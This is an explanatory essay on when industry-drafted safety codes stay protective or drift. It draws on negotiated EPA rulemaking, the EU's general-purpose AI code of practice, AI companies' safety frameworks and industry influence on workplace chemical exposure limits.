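# When industry-drafted safety codes stay protective and when they drift toward convenience

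## What industry-drafted safety codes are and how drift can be measured

A safety code is a written set of safety duties drafted at least partly by the firms or professionals it binds. Such codes cover toys, telephone contracts, fuel blends and, since 2023, the most capable AI models. Some never gain legal force, while others become law. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 consumer schemes, describes how the Toy Industry Association, a trade body, wrote a toy safety standard in 1976 and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission made that standard's successor mandatory in 2012.

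Governments let firms draft rules mainly because firms know things that officials do not. The legal scholar Reiss (2014) points out that industry usually has information nobody else has, and more reason to share it with a friendly regulator. The OECD adds that firms may react sooner than a government to a change in technology, and that governments save money because businesses take over some of the monitoring. It also expects firms to comply more willingly with rules that draw on the industry's own expertise. Firms' own motives include improving their reputation and heading off stricter laws.

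The expertise that makes industry drafters useful also creates a risk, because drafters who understand the hazard also know which duties will cost money. The OECD warns that a text may have to be watered down before an industry will support it. But Tai (2019) argues in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that firms pay to produce information because they are rewarded with influence over the rule, so a regulator that blocks this influence loses some of the information. The practical question is which features of a code keep it protective as the hazard and the commercial pressure grow.

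### Three kinds of scheme

In **self-regulation**, an industry or profession writes and enforces its own code, with little or no state involvement. British payday lenders, who make small short-term loans, tried this in 2012, when they adopted industry standards.

**Negotiated rulemaking** is a US procedure in which an agency and the affected parties seek consensus on a draft rule before the agency formally proposes it. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 provides its statutory basis. Advocates expect it to produce faster rules, fewer lawsuits and more inventive solutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*. In the early 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used it to write standards for cleaner gasoline with car makers, oil companies and environmental groups.

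Under **co-regulation**, industry drafts the code and a public regulator can approve, refuse, enforce or replace it. In Australia, the main telecoms association leads the drafting of the industry's codes, but it must consult the public, consumer representatives and others before the communications regulator can register a code.

These categories blur into one another. The OECD places co-regulation on a continuum between self-regulation and government regulation. It found that governments had a formal role in developing fewer than half of the 23 schemes it studied, and a far smaller role in authorising or enforcing them. The European Union's AI Act also falls somewhere on this continuum. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes it as unusually dependent, compared with other EU product law, on technical standards and codes of practice that industry helps to shape.

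### The safety frameworks of AI companies

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose version 1.0 is dated 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the count was still twelve in September 2026.

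Most frameworks have an if-then structure. The company identifies a route to catastrophe, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The company tests its models against the threshold, usually before release and sometimes during training or after release. If a model reaches it, the company must have specified security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and filters or access limits against misuse. Some companies add a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready.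 Governance provisions set out who makes these decisions and who checks them.

Not every framework has all of these parts. METR found safeguards on release, accountability arrangements and a procedure for updates in all twelve, but capability thresholds in only nine. Nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. (Anthropic, one of the eight, dropped its pause commitment in February 2026.)

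These documents are an unusually pure form of self-regulation. An AI company writes a code only for itself, whereas the OECD has in mind groups of firms that agree on common rules, where a member can at least complain about a rival who cheats. Williams and Freund observe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its reports. Laws in the EU and California now refer to the frameworks, but *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the field was still voluntary in early 2026.

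### Capture and drift

Capture means that rules or their enforcement come to serve the regulated firms at the expense of the people the rules are meant to protect. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test, which The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces. Under their test, the industry must, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest.

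That is hard to prove, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers seldom try. They give the example of US workplace limits on cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi noted in 1992 that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they complied, and presumed that the firms valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a stable rule may just as well reflect inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking, or public support. The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes a legislature has passed, but this method doesn't work for a code that no legislature has addressed.

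A code drifts when it protects less over time, whether or not anyone intended it to. Political scientists often use the word more narrowly. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) defines drift as what happens when people deliberately hold a rule in place while its context shifts. Its example is the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law, so opponents need only block the update. In the wider sense used here, drift takes three forms, which an invented case can illustrate. Suppose an association of warehouses that store lithium batteries has a code that requires staff to test the sprinklers every month and limits each room to 500 battery packs.

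*The text weakens.* After an expensive year the association changes "must test every month" to "should test regularly".

*Practice slackens.* The monthly duty stays in the code, but supervisors begin to sign the test sheet without opening a valve.

The hazard can grow even if the code's text doesn't change. When the association agreed on its limit of 500 packs per room, each pack stored one kilowatt-hour. Ten years later each pack stores five, so a full room holds 2,500 kilowatt-hours instead of 500, even though every member still follows the limit.

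Comparing two editions of the code would reveal the change in wording, and a surprise inspection would reveal the empty signatures. Only someone who monitors the batteries would notice the third problem.

Weakened text is the easiest kind of drift to count, and Zhu has developed a way to measure it in AI safety frameworks. He traced each commitment in one version to its counterpart in the next and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. He counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how binding the duty is, what the company discloses or what consequence follows. Of 306 such changes at seven companies, excluding 173 newly added commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The method gives a lost reporting detail the same weight as a lost safeguard, so the percentage shows the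 direction of the changes in wording but does not measure how much protection was lost. Zhu also relied on language models to code the changes, and no second person coded them independently.

Real cases can combine drift in practice with drift in the written code. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month interval ran out. It then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. Whether this left the public less protected depends on whether better tests made up for less frequent ones, which can't be determined from the policy's wording.

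### Four measures

The most direct evidence that a code protects people is fewer of them coming to harm around member firms than around comparable non-members. Firms that join may have been safer to begin with, so a fair comparison follows both groups from before the code existed. Such evidence is scarce. The OECD acknowledges that most of its 23 case studies had no independent evaluation and that the collection leaves out areas where self-regulation failed. For the gravest AI risks, the measure may be unusable. Aviation and nuclear power learned from their accidents, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave no later chance to apply what was learned.

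One way to measure drift is to compare **a code's strictness with the known hazard**. For the warehouses, this means comparing the permitted energy per room with fire test results. Nobody has an equivalent figure for advanced AI, so Stelling and colleagues instead scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, so it is hard to blame the low scores entirely on the field being new. However, the criteria are based on what other dangerous industries write down rather than on the hazard itself, and the scores depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on stating how much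 risk the company would accept, which may be the most telling result because outsiders have little to measure strictness against without that statement.

One way to measure drift is to have an outsider check whether firms follow the code, since even a strict code protects nobody if firms ignore it. The OECD reports that a 2013 British government survey of payday-loan customers found lenders were not fully following standards they had adopted about a year earlier. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that AI companies also fell short of their pledges to the US government, with scores for sixteen companies ranging from 13.3% to 83.3%. The checker has to come from outside because a firm that grades itself has a reason to be lenient. But an outsider still depends on what the firm lets them see, and even full compliance with a weak code offers little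 protection.

One measure of drift is **the delay between a new hazard and a revised rule**, which runs from the date evidence of the hazard became available to the date a duty addressing it took effect. In the warehouse case, the delay began with the first five-kilowatt-hour packs and hasn't ended, although an inspector would find every room in order. The starting date is open to dispute, since the firms may have known of the hazard before anyone else. Counting revisions doesn't measure this delay. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, up to 3.4, which shows how often the company revised the text but not how soon any revision followed a new hazard.

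### Why satisfaction and signatures are poor evidence

Evaluators of negotiated rules have often asked participants whether they were satisfied, which the legal scholar Cary Coglianese considers a mistake. His article in The Regulatory Review, *Satisfaction Is Not the Same as Policy Success*, uses the EPA's gasoline negotiation as an example. All the participants signed the consensus agreement, and a political scientist who studied the process took their satisfaction as a sign of its success. After the rule took effect, MTBE, the main additive in the new fuel, was found in groundwater across the country, and legislators and regulators moved to ban it.

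The case shows that participants' satisfaction when they sign an agreement is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. It does not prove that negotiation produced a worse rule than the EPA would have written alone, since the agency might have missed the leaks too. Coglianese, in *Is Satisfaction Success?*, adds that surveys of participants leave out everyone who did not take part, which in this case would include most of the people who drank the water. He also suspects that satisfaction may be a bad sign, because regulation exists to make firms do what they otherwise would not, and a rule that pleases them may require too little. A survey taken when the parties agree also cannot measure drift, because it cannot record anything that happens later.

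The number of signatories deserves more attention, because a code that few firms join protects few people, and the OECD counts wide participation among the conditions of success. But an association can raise that number by weakening the code until everyone will sign, and firms that sign may not act. Of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published no framework, including Mistral; IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on a wider range of safety practices, gave failing marks both to Mistral and to xAI, which does have a framework. The number of signatories also does not fall when a code drifts. The battery association could soften its sprinkler rule,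 sign blank test sheets and store five times as much energy in its rooms without losing any members.

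## Who sits at the drafting table

Negotiated rulemaking gives firms a formal seat on the committee that drafts a rule they will have to follow. US agencies must publish the names of the proposed members, and researchers have compared the results of negotiated and ordinary rulemaking. This makes it a good source of evidence on whether industry's participation changes what a rule requires.

### From convening to final rule

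A US agency normally drafts a proposed rule itself, publishes it, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law does not specify how an agency should develop the proposal, so some affected groups may have no say until it is published. Negotiated rulemaking adds a committee stage before this process.

The agency first asks whether the subject suits negotiation. It may use a convener, a neutral person who sounds out the likely parties. Under the 1990 Act, the head of the agency must consider whether the rule would significantly affect only a limited number of identifiable interests, and whether a balanced committee is reasonably likely to negotiate in good faith and agree within a fixed time (Schuck and Kochevar, *Reg Neg Redux*, 2014).

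The agency then publishes a notice that names the affected interests and the people it proposes to represent them. Anyone who expects to be significantly affected but not adequately represented by the proposed members has at least 30 days to apply for a seat. The Act limits a committee to 25 members, unless the agency head decides it needs more, and requires at least one member to represent the agency. Congress based the Act on advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studied government procedure. ACUS's *Procedures for Negotiating Proposed Regulations* (1982) set a stricter standard for balance, recommending about 15 participants and no more than a third of the seats for any one interest.

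The committee generally meets in public, often under an impartial facilitator. Consensus means every interest agrees, unless the members unanimously choose a looser definition. A firm on the committee can therefore block a consensus, but it cannot stop the agency from writing a rule without one. If the members reach consensus, they send the agency a draft, which the agency is expected to use as the basis of its proposed rule. Public comment and a final rule follow as usual. The agency can still depart from the draft, members can still oppose it, and courts give the final rule no extra deference.

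### What Harter promised

Philip Harter, an administrative law expert, wrote the 1982 report on which ACUS based its advice. He thought federal rulemaking suffered from a "malaise" because agencies and affected parties dealt with each other defensively and at arm's length. He expected face-to-face negotiation to save time and money, improve the exchange of information and remove most of the controversy that usually followed a proposal. He also argued that a rule the affected interests had developed and supported would have a political legitimacy that other rules arguably lacked.

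Harter was more careful about lawsuits than members of Congress were. He predicted fewer of them but expected some parties to sue anyway, as Coglianese (1997) points out in *Assessing Consensus*. Members of Congress and their witnesses repeated that about 80% of the EPA's rules ended up in court, and they presented negotiation as a remedy. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the EPA, and learned from agency staff that it wasn't based on any systematic analysis. When he checked the court dockets for 1987 to 1991, he found a rate of 26%.

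### Coglianese's count

Coglianese searched for every negotiated rulemaking that a federal agency had announced by the end of 1996, and found 67. Agencies had abandoned 13 and were still working on 19. That left 35 completed rules, out of roughly 47,600 final rules issued since 1983. These took an average of 835 days (median 651) from the notice of intent to negotiate to the final rule. Rules for operating Chicago's drawbridges took 179 days, while standards to protect farmworkers from pesticides took 2,528.

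These figures need a comparison, and Coglianese made one for the EPA because it had completed the most negotiated rules. To compare speed, he used an earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong of 150 of the more substantial EPA rules begun between 1986 and 1989. To compare lawsuit rates, he used court records, with separate rates for significant rules under the main air and hazardous-waste statutes. "Major" rules are mostly those with an annual economic impact above $100 million.

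| Measure | Negotiated EPA rules | EPA rules used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Median time | 777 days | 872 days |
| Challenged in court | 6 of 12 (50%) | 26% of all rules; 35% of significant air and waste rules |
| Challenged, major rules only | 3 of 4 (75%) | 57% of major air and waste rules |
| Challenged, other significant rules | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 30% of other significant air and waste rules |

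The saving of about three months may not be real. Coglianese counted from when the EPA announced a negotiation, while Kerwin and Furlong counted from when a rule entered the agency's internal tracking system. The four negotiated rules in both studies averaged 647 days by his method and 778 by theirs. He also calculated that if the EPA had finished its three pending negotiated rules at the end of 1996, the average for all fifteen would have been 1,129 days.

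Opponents took six of the twelve negotiated rules to court. At the 35% rate, they would have challenged about four. A difference of two rules is too small to show that negotiation provokes lawsuits. But six challenges out of twelve are evidence against some advocates' claim that negotiation almost eliminates lawsuits, especially since agencies tended to choose subjects on which agreement looked likely.

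Some of the lawsuits came from groups that had never had a seat on the committee. In the negotiation over wood furniture coatings, environmental groups worried that manufacturers would switch to other hazardous chemicals, so the committee agreed to add a list of chemicals "of potential concern". Three chemical trade associations from outside the committee then challenged the list in court. The environmental groups might have found it harder to get the list if those associations had been on the committee. Participants in a negotiation sometimes sued too. An asbestos industry association signed a limited consensus on asbestos in schools and then sued over the final rule, which the court upheld.

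### Harter's objections

Harter disputed the figures on speed. According to Freeman and Langbein's *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000), he argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as completed. Harter calculated that negotiation cut the time the EPA needed by about 32%.

Harter had implied that Coglianese measured the time from earlier notices, but Coglianese replied that he had measured it from the notice of intent to negotiate. Harter also complained that amendments to the Clean Air Act had delayed one of the rules, on leaks from chemical equipment. Coglianese answered that new legislation delays ordinary rules too.

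The EPA average depends partly on whether it includes negotiations that fail. One party left the farmworker talks, the committee never reached full consensus, and the EPA took nearly seven years to finish the rule. Without that rule, the average falls from 1,013 days to about 876. Excluding it makes sense for measuring how long a successful negotiation takes. But an agency deciding whether to negotiate cannot know in advance that everyone will stay, so the average it uses should include the failures.

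Harter argued that none of the rules challenged in court reflected the consensus that the participants had proposed. If so, the lawsuits may have stemmed from the EPA's later changes or from parts of the rules that the committees had not negotiated. Coglianese answered that outsiders had challenged provisions that participants had accepted, as with the furniture coatings. Chemical companies had also challenged the negotiated part of the equipment leaks rule. An EPA official told Coglianese that he had known during the talks that the industry was overlooking an issue with compressors. The EPA changed the compressor requirements as part of a settlement with the companies.

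Harter's last argument was that speed and lawsuits mattered little because negotiated rules were better. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that Harter had no credible evidence for this.

### What participants reported

Kerwin and Laura Langbein, a professor of public affairs, interviewed participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and six ordinary ones, matched by date, statute, complexity, depth of disagreement and other factors. They asked each person the same questions about the rule that person had worked on, then compared the answers themselves rather than asking participants to compare the two procedures.

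Participants in negotiated rulemaking were more satisfied than those in ordinary rulemaking, even after the researchers allowed for the type of rule, the participant's affiliation and the perceived economic benefits. In the negotiations, 62% said they had gained new information about technical matters, the issues or other parties' positions, compared with 17% in ordinary rulemaking. Nearly a fifth of participants in ordinary rulemaking said they had learned nothing new, while nobody in the negotiations said so.

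Participants in negotiated rules and in ordinary rulemaking were about equally likely to say that some party had disproportionate influence (48% and 44%). Both groups most often named the EPA itself and big business.

Smaller groups found negotiation expensive. Among environmental groups, 42% said the decision to take part had been difficult, compared with 23% of businesses. Big businesses reported spending an average of $432,000 on research and information, while environmental groups were among those that spent the least. Yet environmental groups estimated that the negotiation took half their available resources, about twice the average for all participants. These differences in spending were not statistically significant, and small groups reported a similar disadvantage in ordinary rulemaking.

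The favourable results should be treated with some caution. Langbein co-wrote both the study and the article that used it to recommend more negotiation, and the EPA, whose procedure she was assessing, provided research support. Coglianese also noted that seven of the eight negotiations had succeeded, and that only six of the 101 people interviewed about them came from the one that failed. The researchers left out the farmworker negotiation because they had trouble finding participants. People from failed talks would probably have been less satisfied.

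Neither study shows whether negotiated rules protected people better. Coglianese counted days and lawsuits, but companies may sue because a rule is strict and environmental groups because it is lax. Kerwin and Langbein recorded participants' opinions of the rules and, as Freeman and Langbein acknowledge, did not measure the rules' quality objectively. Participants also rated the process more highly when they thought the rule benefited their own organisation. To find out whether the asbestos rule protected schoolchildren, a researcher would need fibre measurements from classrooms before and after it took effect, and an estimate of what the EPA would have required on its own.

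### Capture through seats, staff and information

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A favourable rule can be worth a great deal to each firm, while each member of the public may lose too little to fight it. This stronger incentive could give firms influence on a drafting committee in several ways.

The most obvious way to influence a committee's outcome is to choose its members. Critics of negotiated rulemaking feared that an agency, alone or in collusion with powerful groups, could settle the outcome this way. The right to apply for a seat offers some protection, although 12% of the participants whom Kerwin and Langbein interviewed said they had needed to press the agency for one. Even a limit on each interest's share of seats may not produce balance. On the EPA's gasoline committee, renewable fuel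 producers sat alongside car makers and oil companies. Under the one-third limit that ACUS recommended, three industries that counted as separate interests could together have held most of the seats. They would not necessarily have voted together, since business representatives often disagreed with one another.

Staff time matters because much of the work happens outside the main meetings. Most participants said subgroups played a part in decisions, and more than nine in ten said some results of informal talks had ended up in the rule. A large trade association has enough staff to follow several subgroups and private conversations, which an environmental group with one specialist cannot do.

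Firms can also gain influence through what they know. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for gaining control over a rule by producing more technical material than others have the resources to process. Several people told Kerwin and Langbein that they had struggled to absorb the volume and complexity of what the committee received. Withholding information can also give a party influence. Where participants said that necessary information was missing, 31% of the explanations were that somebody had it and did not share it. No environmental representative reported having all the information they needed, while business representatives reported having it in 70% of their answers. A committee depends on companies even more when it sets an exposure limit from data that only they hold.

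Participants in negotiated rulemaking did not report clearly more lopsided influence than participants in ordinary rulemaking, which suggests that a formal seat is not the main source of industry's influence. Freeman and Langbein conclude that negotiation may at worst allow partial capture, but no more than the ordinary procedure does. That seems a fair reading of the interviews. Companies have more money and better information under either procedure, and they talk to officials in both.

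But the interviews are a weak test of information capture, because a participant who never learns that a cheaper safeguard exists will not report that somebody kept it off the agenda. The two sets of rules also differed in subject. In the negotiations, 58% of participants identified issues of compliance and implementation, and 31% identified issues about the standard itself, such as its level or timing. In ordinary rulemaking, the figures were 39% and 52%. The finding of equal influence is therefore weaker evidence of what happens when firms help decide how strict a limit should be.

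In the gasoline negotiation, 36% of the answers about who had disproportionate influence named the regulated businesses, while none did in the other negotiations. An average across all eight negotiations can hide this imbalance. The gasoline rule's main additive later turned up in groundwater, but the interviews do not show that the companies' influence led to the choice of additive.

### How the EU drafted its AI code

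The EU used a different arrangement for its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models that can perform many kinds of task. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, appointed independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups, and these experts wrote the drafts, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The companies did not have to reach a consensus with anyone. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that 13 experts took part and more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed. The stakeholders included model developers, businesses that build on the models, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups.

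All of these could take part in plenary meetings, but the companies that develop the models also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The European Commission said this was because these companies were the "main addressees of the Code".

The first draft drew on a public consultation and one of these company workshops. It came out on 14 November 2024, and the working groups discussed it the following week. The European Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* records that participants had two weeks to send written comments. A deadline this short favours organisations with staff to spare, although the chairs still received 354 submissions. The second draft followed on 19 December and drew 336. The third came out in March 2025, with comments due by the end of that month, and the chairs delivered the final code in July.

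The chairs said at the outset that they might adjust the measures in response to comments and would add detail. They also intended to keep duties proportionate to the risks and to give smaller companies simpler ways to comply. They reported in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that feedback had led to "substantial changes", and that they had refined the commitments and measures while keeping the code's objectives.

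Substantial changes can strengthen or weaken a code. Applying Zhu's method to the successive drafts would help show which happened here. Determining whether the company workshops were responsible would also require a record of what the companies asked for in them.

IAPP reports that industry groups mostly found the code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. These opposing complaints do not prove that the drafters got the balance right, since each side would object to any text that fell short of what it wanted.

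The separate workshops give some weight to the complaint about deference, because other participants did not have access to the drafters on the same terms as companies. But the Commission had a serious reason for holding them, since the companies would have to carry out the duties and knew things about their models that the chairs needed to know. Other groups could also contribute through the plenary, the working groups and written comments. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) adds that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations to further discussions, though by then the text had gone through three drafts.

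Separate meetings also limit what participants can learn from one another. In the American interviews, participants in negotiated rulemaking named one another as their main source of learning nearly four times as often as they named the EPA. When a company tells a mixed committee that a test is impractical, an environmental group or a rival firm can dispute it on the spot. In a workshop for companies alone, a rival might still object, but the chairs would have to think of the public-interest objections themselves or have the claim checked elsewhere.

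The independent chairs could keep a duty in the text even if every company opposed it, which a committee bound by consensus could not do. The companies' leverage was that they could refuse to sign, which gave the chairs a reason to ask in each round what the companies would accept.

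## How safety limits come to match what industry already does

Companies can influence a safety limit without voting on it, because the people who set the limit need data and companies often hold most of it. Workplace exposure limits for chemicals are a well-documented example. Researchers have compared these limits with the studies cited to support them, and critics have traced some of the limits to letters and phone calls from manufacturers.

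### What a threshold limit value is

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) publishes threshold limit values, or TLVs, for chemicals in workplace air. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines a TLV as a concentration that nearly all workers can be exposed to day after day, over a working lifetime, without adverse health effects. Most TLVs are averages over an eight-hour day and a 40-hour week. TLVs do not protect everyone, because age, genes and existing illness make some people more sensitive.

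Despite its name, ACGIH is a private association of workplace health professionals. It does not intend TLVs to serve as law, but governments have used them that way. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted almost the whole 1968 list in the early 1970s and a newer list in 1989. A court overturned the second adoption in 1992, which left most US legal limits at their 1968 values. West Germany, Britain, Japan and Sweden also drew on TLVs for their own lists.

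The committee that sets the values began with government officials and soon added academics and industry consultants, though the consultants officially did not vote. The 1979 edition of the list, ACGIH's *Threshold Limit Values for Chemical Substances and Physical Agents*, names 20 members, mostly from public agencies and universities, and seven consultants. It does not give the consultants' employers, but two worked for chemical companies, Theodore Torkelson for Dow Chemical and James Morgan for DuPont. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, found from committee minutes that company representatives had taken primary responsibility for reviewing the evidence on their own employers' major products.

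In this case, therefore, industry influenced a professional body rather than writing its own limits. The committee had few sources of data other than industry. Before 1971 no federal agency regulated hazards across general industry, state agencies had little money, and academics depended on companies for research funds and access to workplaces. Even so, companies shared little data. In 1969 Herbert Stokinger, a government toxicologist who chaired the committee, called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic".

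### Comparing the limits with their own evidence

ACGIH cites the evidence for each limit in a companion volume, the *Documentation*. In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) checked whether the cited studies of people supported the limits.

Roach and Rappaport began with the 1976 edition, which covered 488 chemicals. For 225 of these, the limit was based at least partly on human evidence. They obtained 80% of the published human studies and excluded those that were unclear about the exposure, the number of people or the number harmed. That left 158 groups of people exposed to 70 substances, with a median group size of ten or eleven. For each group, they recorded the concentration in the air and the share of people who had the effect that the limit was meant to prevent.

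Among people exposed at or below the 1976 limits, 17% had the effect (464 of 2,706). For irritants, the figure was 53%. Roach and Rappaport then examined the 1986 edition, this time looking only for exposures at or below the limits. They found usable data on 72 groups and 29 substances, and 14% of people had the effect (463 of 3,238). If the limits had protected nearly all workers, both percentages should have been close to zero.

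They also used r² to test what the limits did correspond to. This number, from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another explains.

| Comparison | r² in the 1976 set | r² in the 1986 set |
|---|---|---|
| The limit and the exposures in the cited studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Exposure as a multiple of the limit and the share of people harmed | 0.005 | 0.17 |

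In the 1986 set, the limits tracked the exposures researchers had measured. That relationship was much stronger than the one between harm and how far exposure was above or below the limit. A typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure in the studies cited for it. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the limits appeared to represent levels the committee thought industry could attain, although they acknowledged that its exact reasons were "a matter of conjecture".

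The correlations alone cannot prove this. A very toxic chemical should have a low limit, and companies and researchers would also try to keep exposure to it low, so limits and exposures would be correlated even if the committee considered only health. Companies may also have reduced exposures to meet an earlier limit. Some of the groups were volunteers whom researchers exposed in test chambers, so their exposures did not reflect industrial practice. The 1986 analysis also left out exposures above the limit, which by itself tends to produce a correlation. The increase from 0.26 to 0.61 is therefore poor evidence that the limits had moved closer to industry practice.

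The percentages are stronger evidence that the limits did not protect nearly all workers. One study lowers both averages because only 4% of its 1,182 workers exposed to the explosive tetryl were affected. Without it, the figures would be 27% for 1976 and 20% for 1986. But the effects included slight irritation as well as serious illness, and some people may have had symptoms for other reasons.

Roach and Rappaport's most persuasive evidence came from rereading the papers on 28 substances. For 21 of them, researchers had reported adverse effects below the 1976 limit. For example, the committee had recommended a limit of 0.1 parts per million for chlorine dioxide to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but a study of a pulp factory had found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers exposed to less than that. It is hard to see how that study could have supported the limit, though it doesn't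 show why the committee chose 0.1.

### Evidence that nobody else could check

Castleman and Ziem read the 1986 *Documentation* for every chemical and judged whether unpublished company communications had been important when the committee set the limit or classified the substance as a carcinogen. They found that these communications had been important for 104 substances, more than a sixth of the list. For 15 of them, the limit was based only on company communications. The count involved judgement, and they accepted that other experts might produce a slightly different set.

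Unpublished data can be sound, and some companies sent detailed animal studies when asked. But Castleman and Ziem could find written copies of far less than half of the material. Dow sent nothing on the 33 chemicals the New Jersey Department of Health asked it about in 1985. For zinc stearate, a powder used in rubber making, the *Documentation* cited industry observations over many years that had "revealed no adverse effects". B.F. Goodrich, which had supplied this information, said it had thrown away the correspondence and that there had been no organised study of the workers.

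The lead limit shows more directly how feasibility could affect a number. In 1957 the committee raised its limit for inorganic lead from 0.15 to 0.20 milligrams per cubic metre. The first edition of the *Documentation* justified the change on health grounds, saying that urine tests at the old limit had not indicated harmful exposure, but it gave no reference. Later editions said that the old limit had proved "difficult to achieve in many industries". The committee had returned to 0.15 by 1973.

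The limit for tetraethyl and tetramethyl lead, two petrol additives, was initially 0.075. In 1967 Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's leading medical expert, wrote privately to Stokinger that he "would not take the risk" of exposing a group of men to that level. He wanted the committee to withdraw both limits, but the following year it raised them to 0.10 for tetraethyl lead and 0.15 for tetramethyl lead. The day before the meeting, a DuPont employee had reported average exposures of up to 0.121 and 0.179, with no significant rise in the workers' urinary lead above a "high normal". The new limits were much closer to these exposures. Castleman and Ziem found no written version of the report and concluded that it was probably made by telephone.

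In other cases, companies seem to have recommended limits looser than they could achieve. Hervey Elkins, a longtime committee member, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often proposed values "much above the action levels used in their own plants". If he was right, these companies already ran their plants more cautiously than their proposed limits required, so they were not mistaking what was feasible for what was safe.

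### The committee's defence and its later rules

The committee's leaders denied that TLVs were anything other than health limits. Ernest Mastromatteo, its chair in 1988, said that the committee derived them from published research on people and animals, and that they might not protect some unusually susceptible workers. Stokinger said that in more than 40 years no worker whose exposures stayed within the limits had suffered serious health effects.

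Stokinger's claim is hard to reconcile with the committee's revisions. Between 1945 and 1988, the recommended limit for vinyl chloride, which causes cancer, fell from 500 parts per million to 5. Even *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents* (Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel, 2011), a sympathetic history, calls the claim arguable for chemicals that received limits before 1980 and later proved carcinogenic.

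Paustenbach and colleagues offer a better defence of the limits, arguing that they did a great deal of good despite being imperfect. They say exposure limits spared millions of people serious illness, and that large US companies usually reduced concentrations when they expected a limit to fall. A limit close to current practice can still force the worst workplaces to improve. But they acknowledge in the same history that levels low enough to protect highly susceptible people had traditionally been "judged infeasible". Regulators can reasonably consider feasibility, but it means the values were not based purely on health.

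ACGIH later tightened its rules on conflicts of interest. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2000), revised in 2007, requires members and consultants to declare their interests every year, orally to their committee and in writing. The written declarations are confidential, and committees deliberate in private. The *Operations Manual Threshold Limit Values (TLV®) for Chemical Substances Committee* (2020) requires most members to come from universities or government. An employee of a major producer of a chemical may not write its documentation or discuss or vote on its limit, but may still discuss the science. The same restrictions apply to an official who helps write regulations for the chemical. Under the manual, the committee should also rely on peer-reviewed research whenever possible.

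These rules would have prevented Torkelson from drafting the case for a limit on a Dow product, but they could not correct the committee's existing limits. Castleman and Ziem report in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists* (1994) that when ACGIH revised its *Documentation* in the early 1990s, it removed the citations to unpublished company communications but did not review the limits based on them. Removing the citations made the limits look better supported but did not make them safer.

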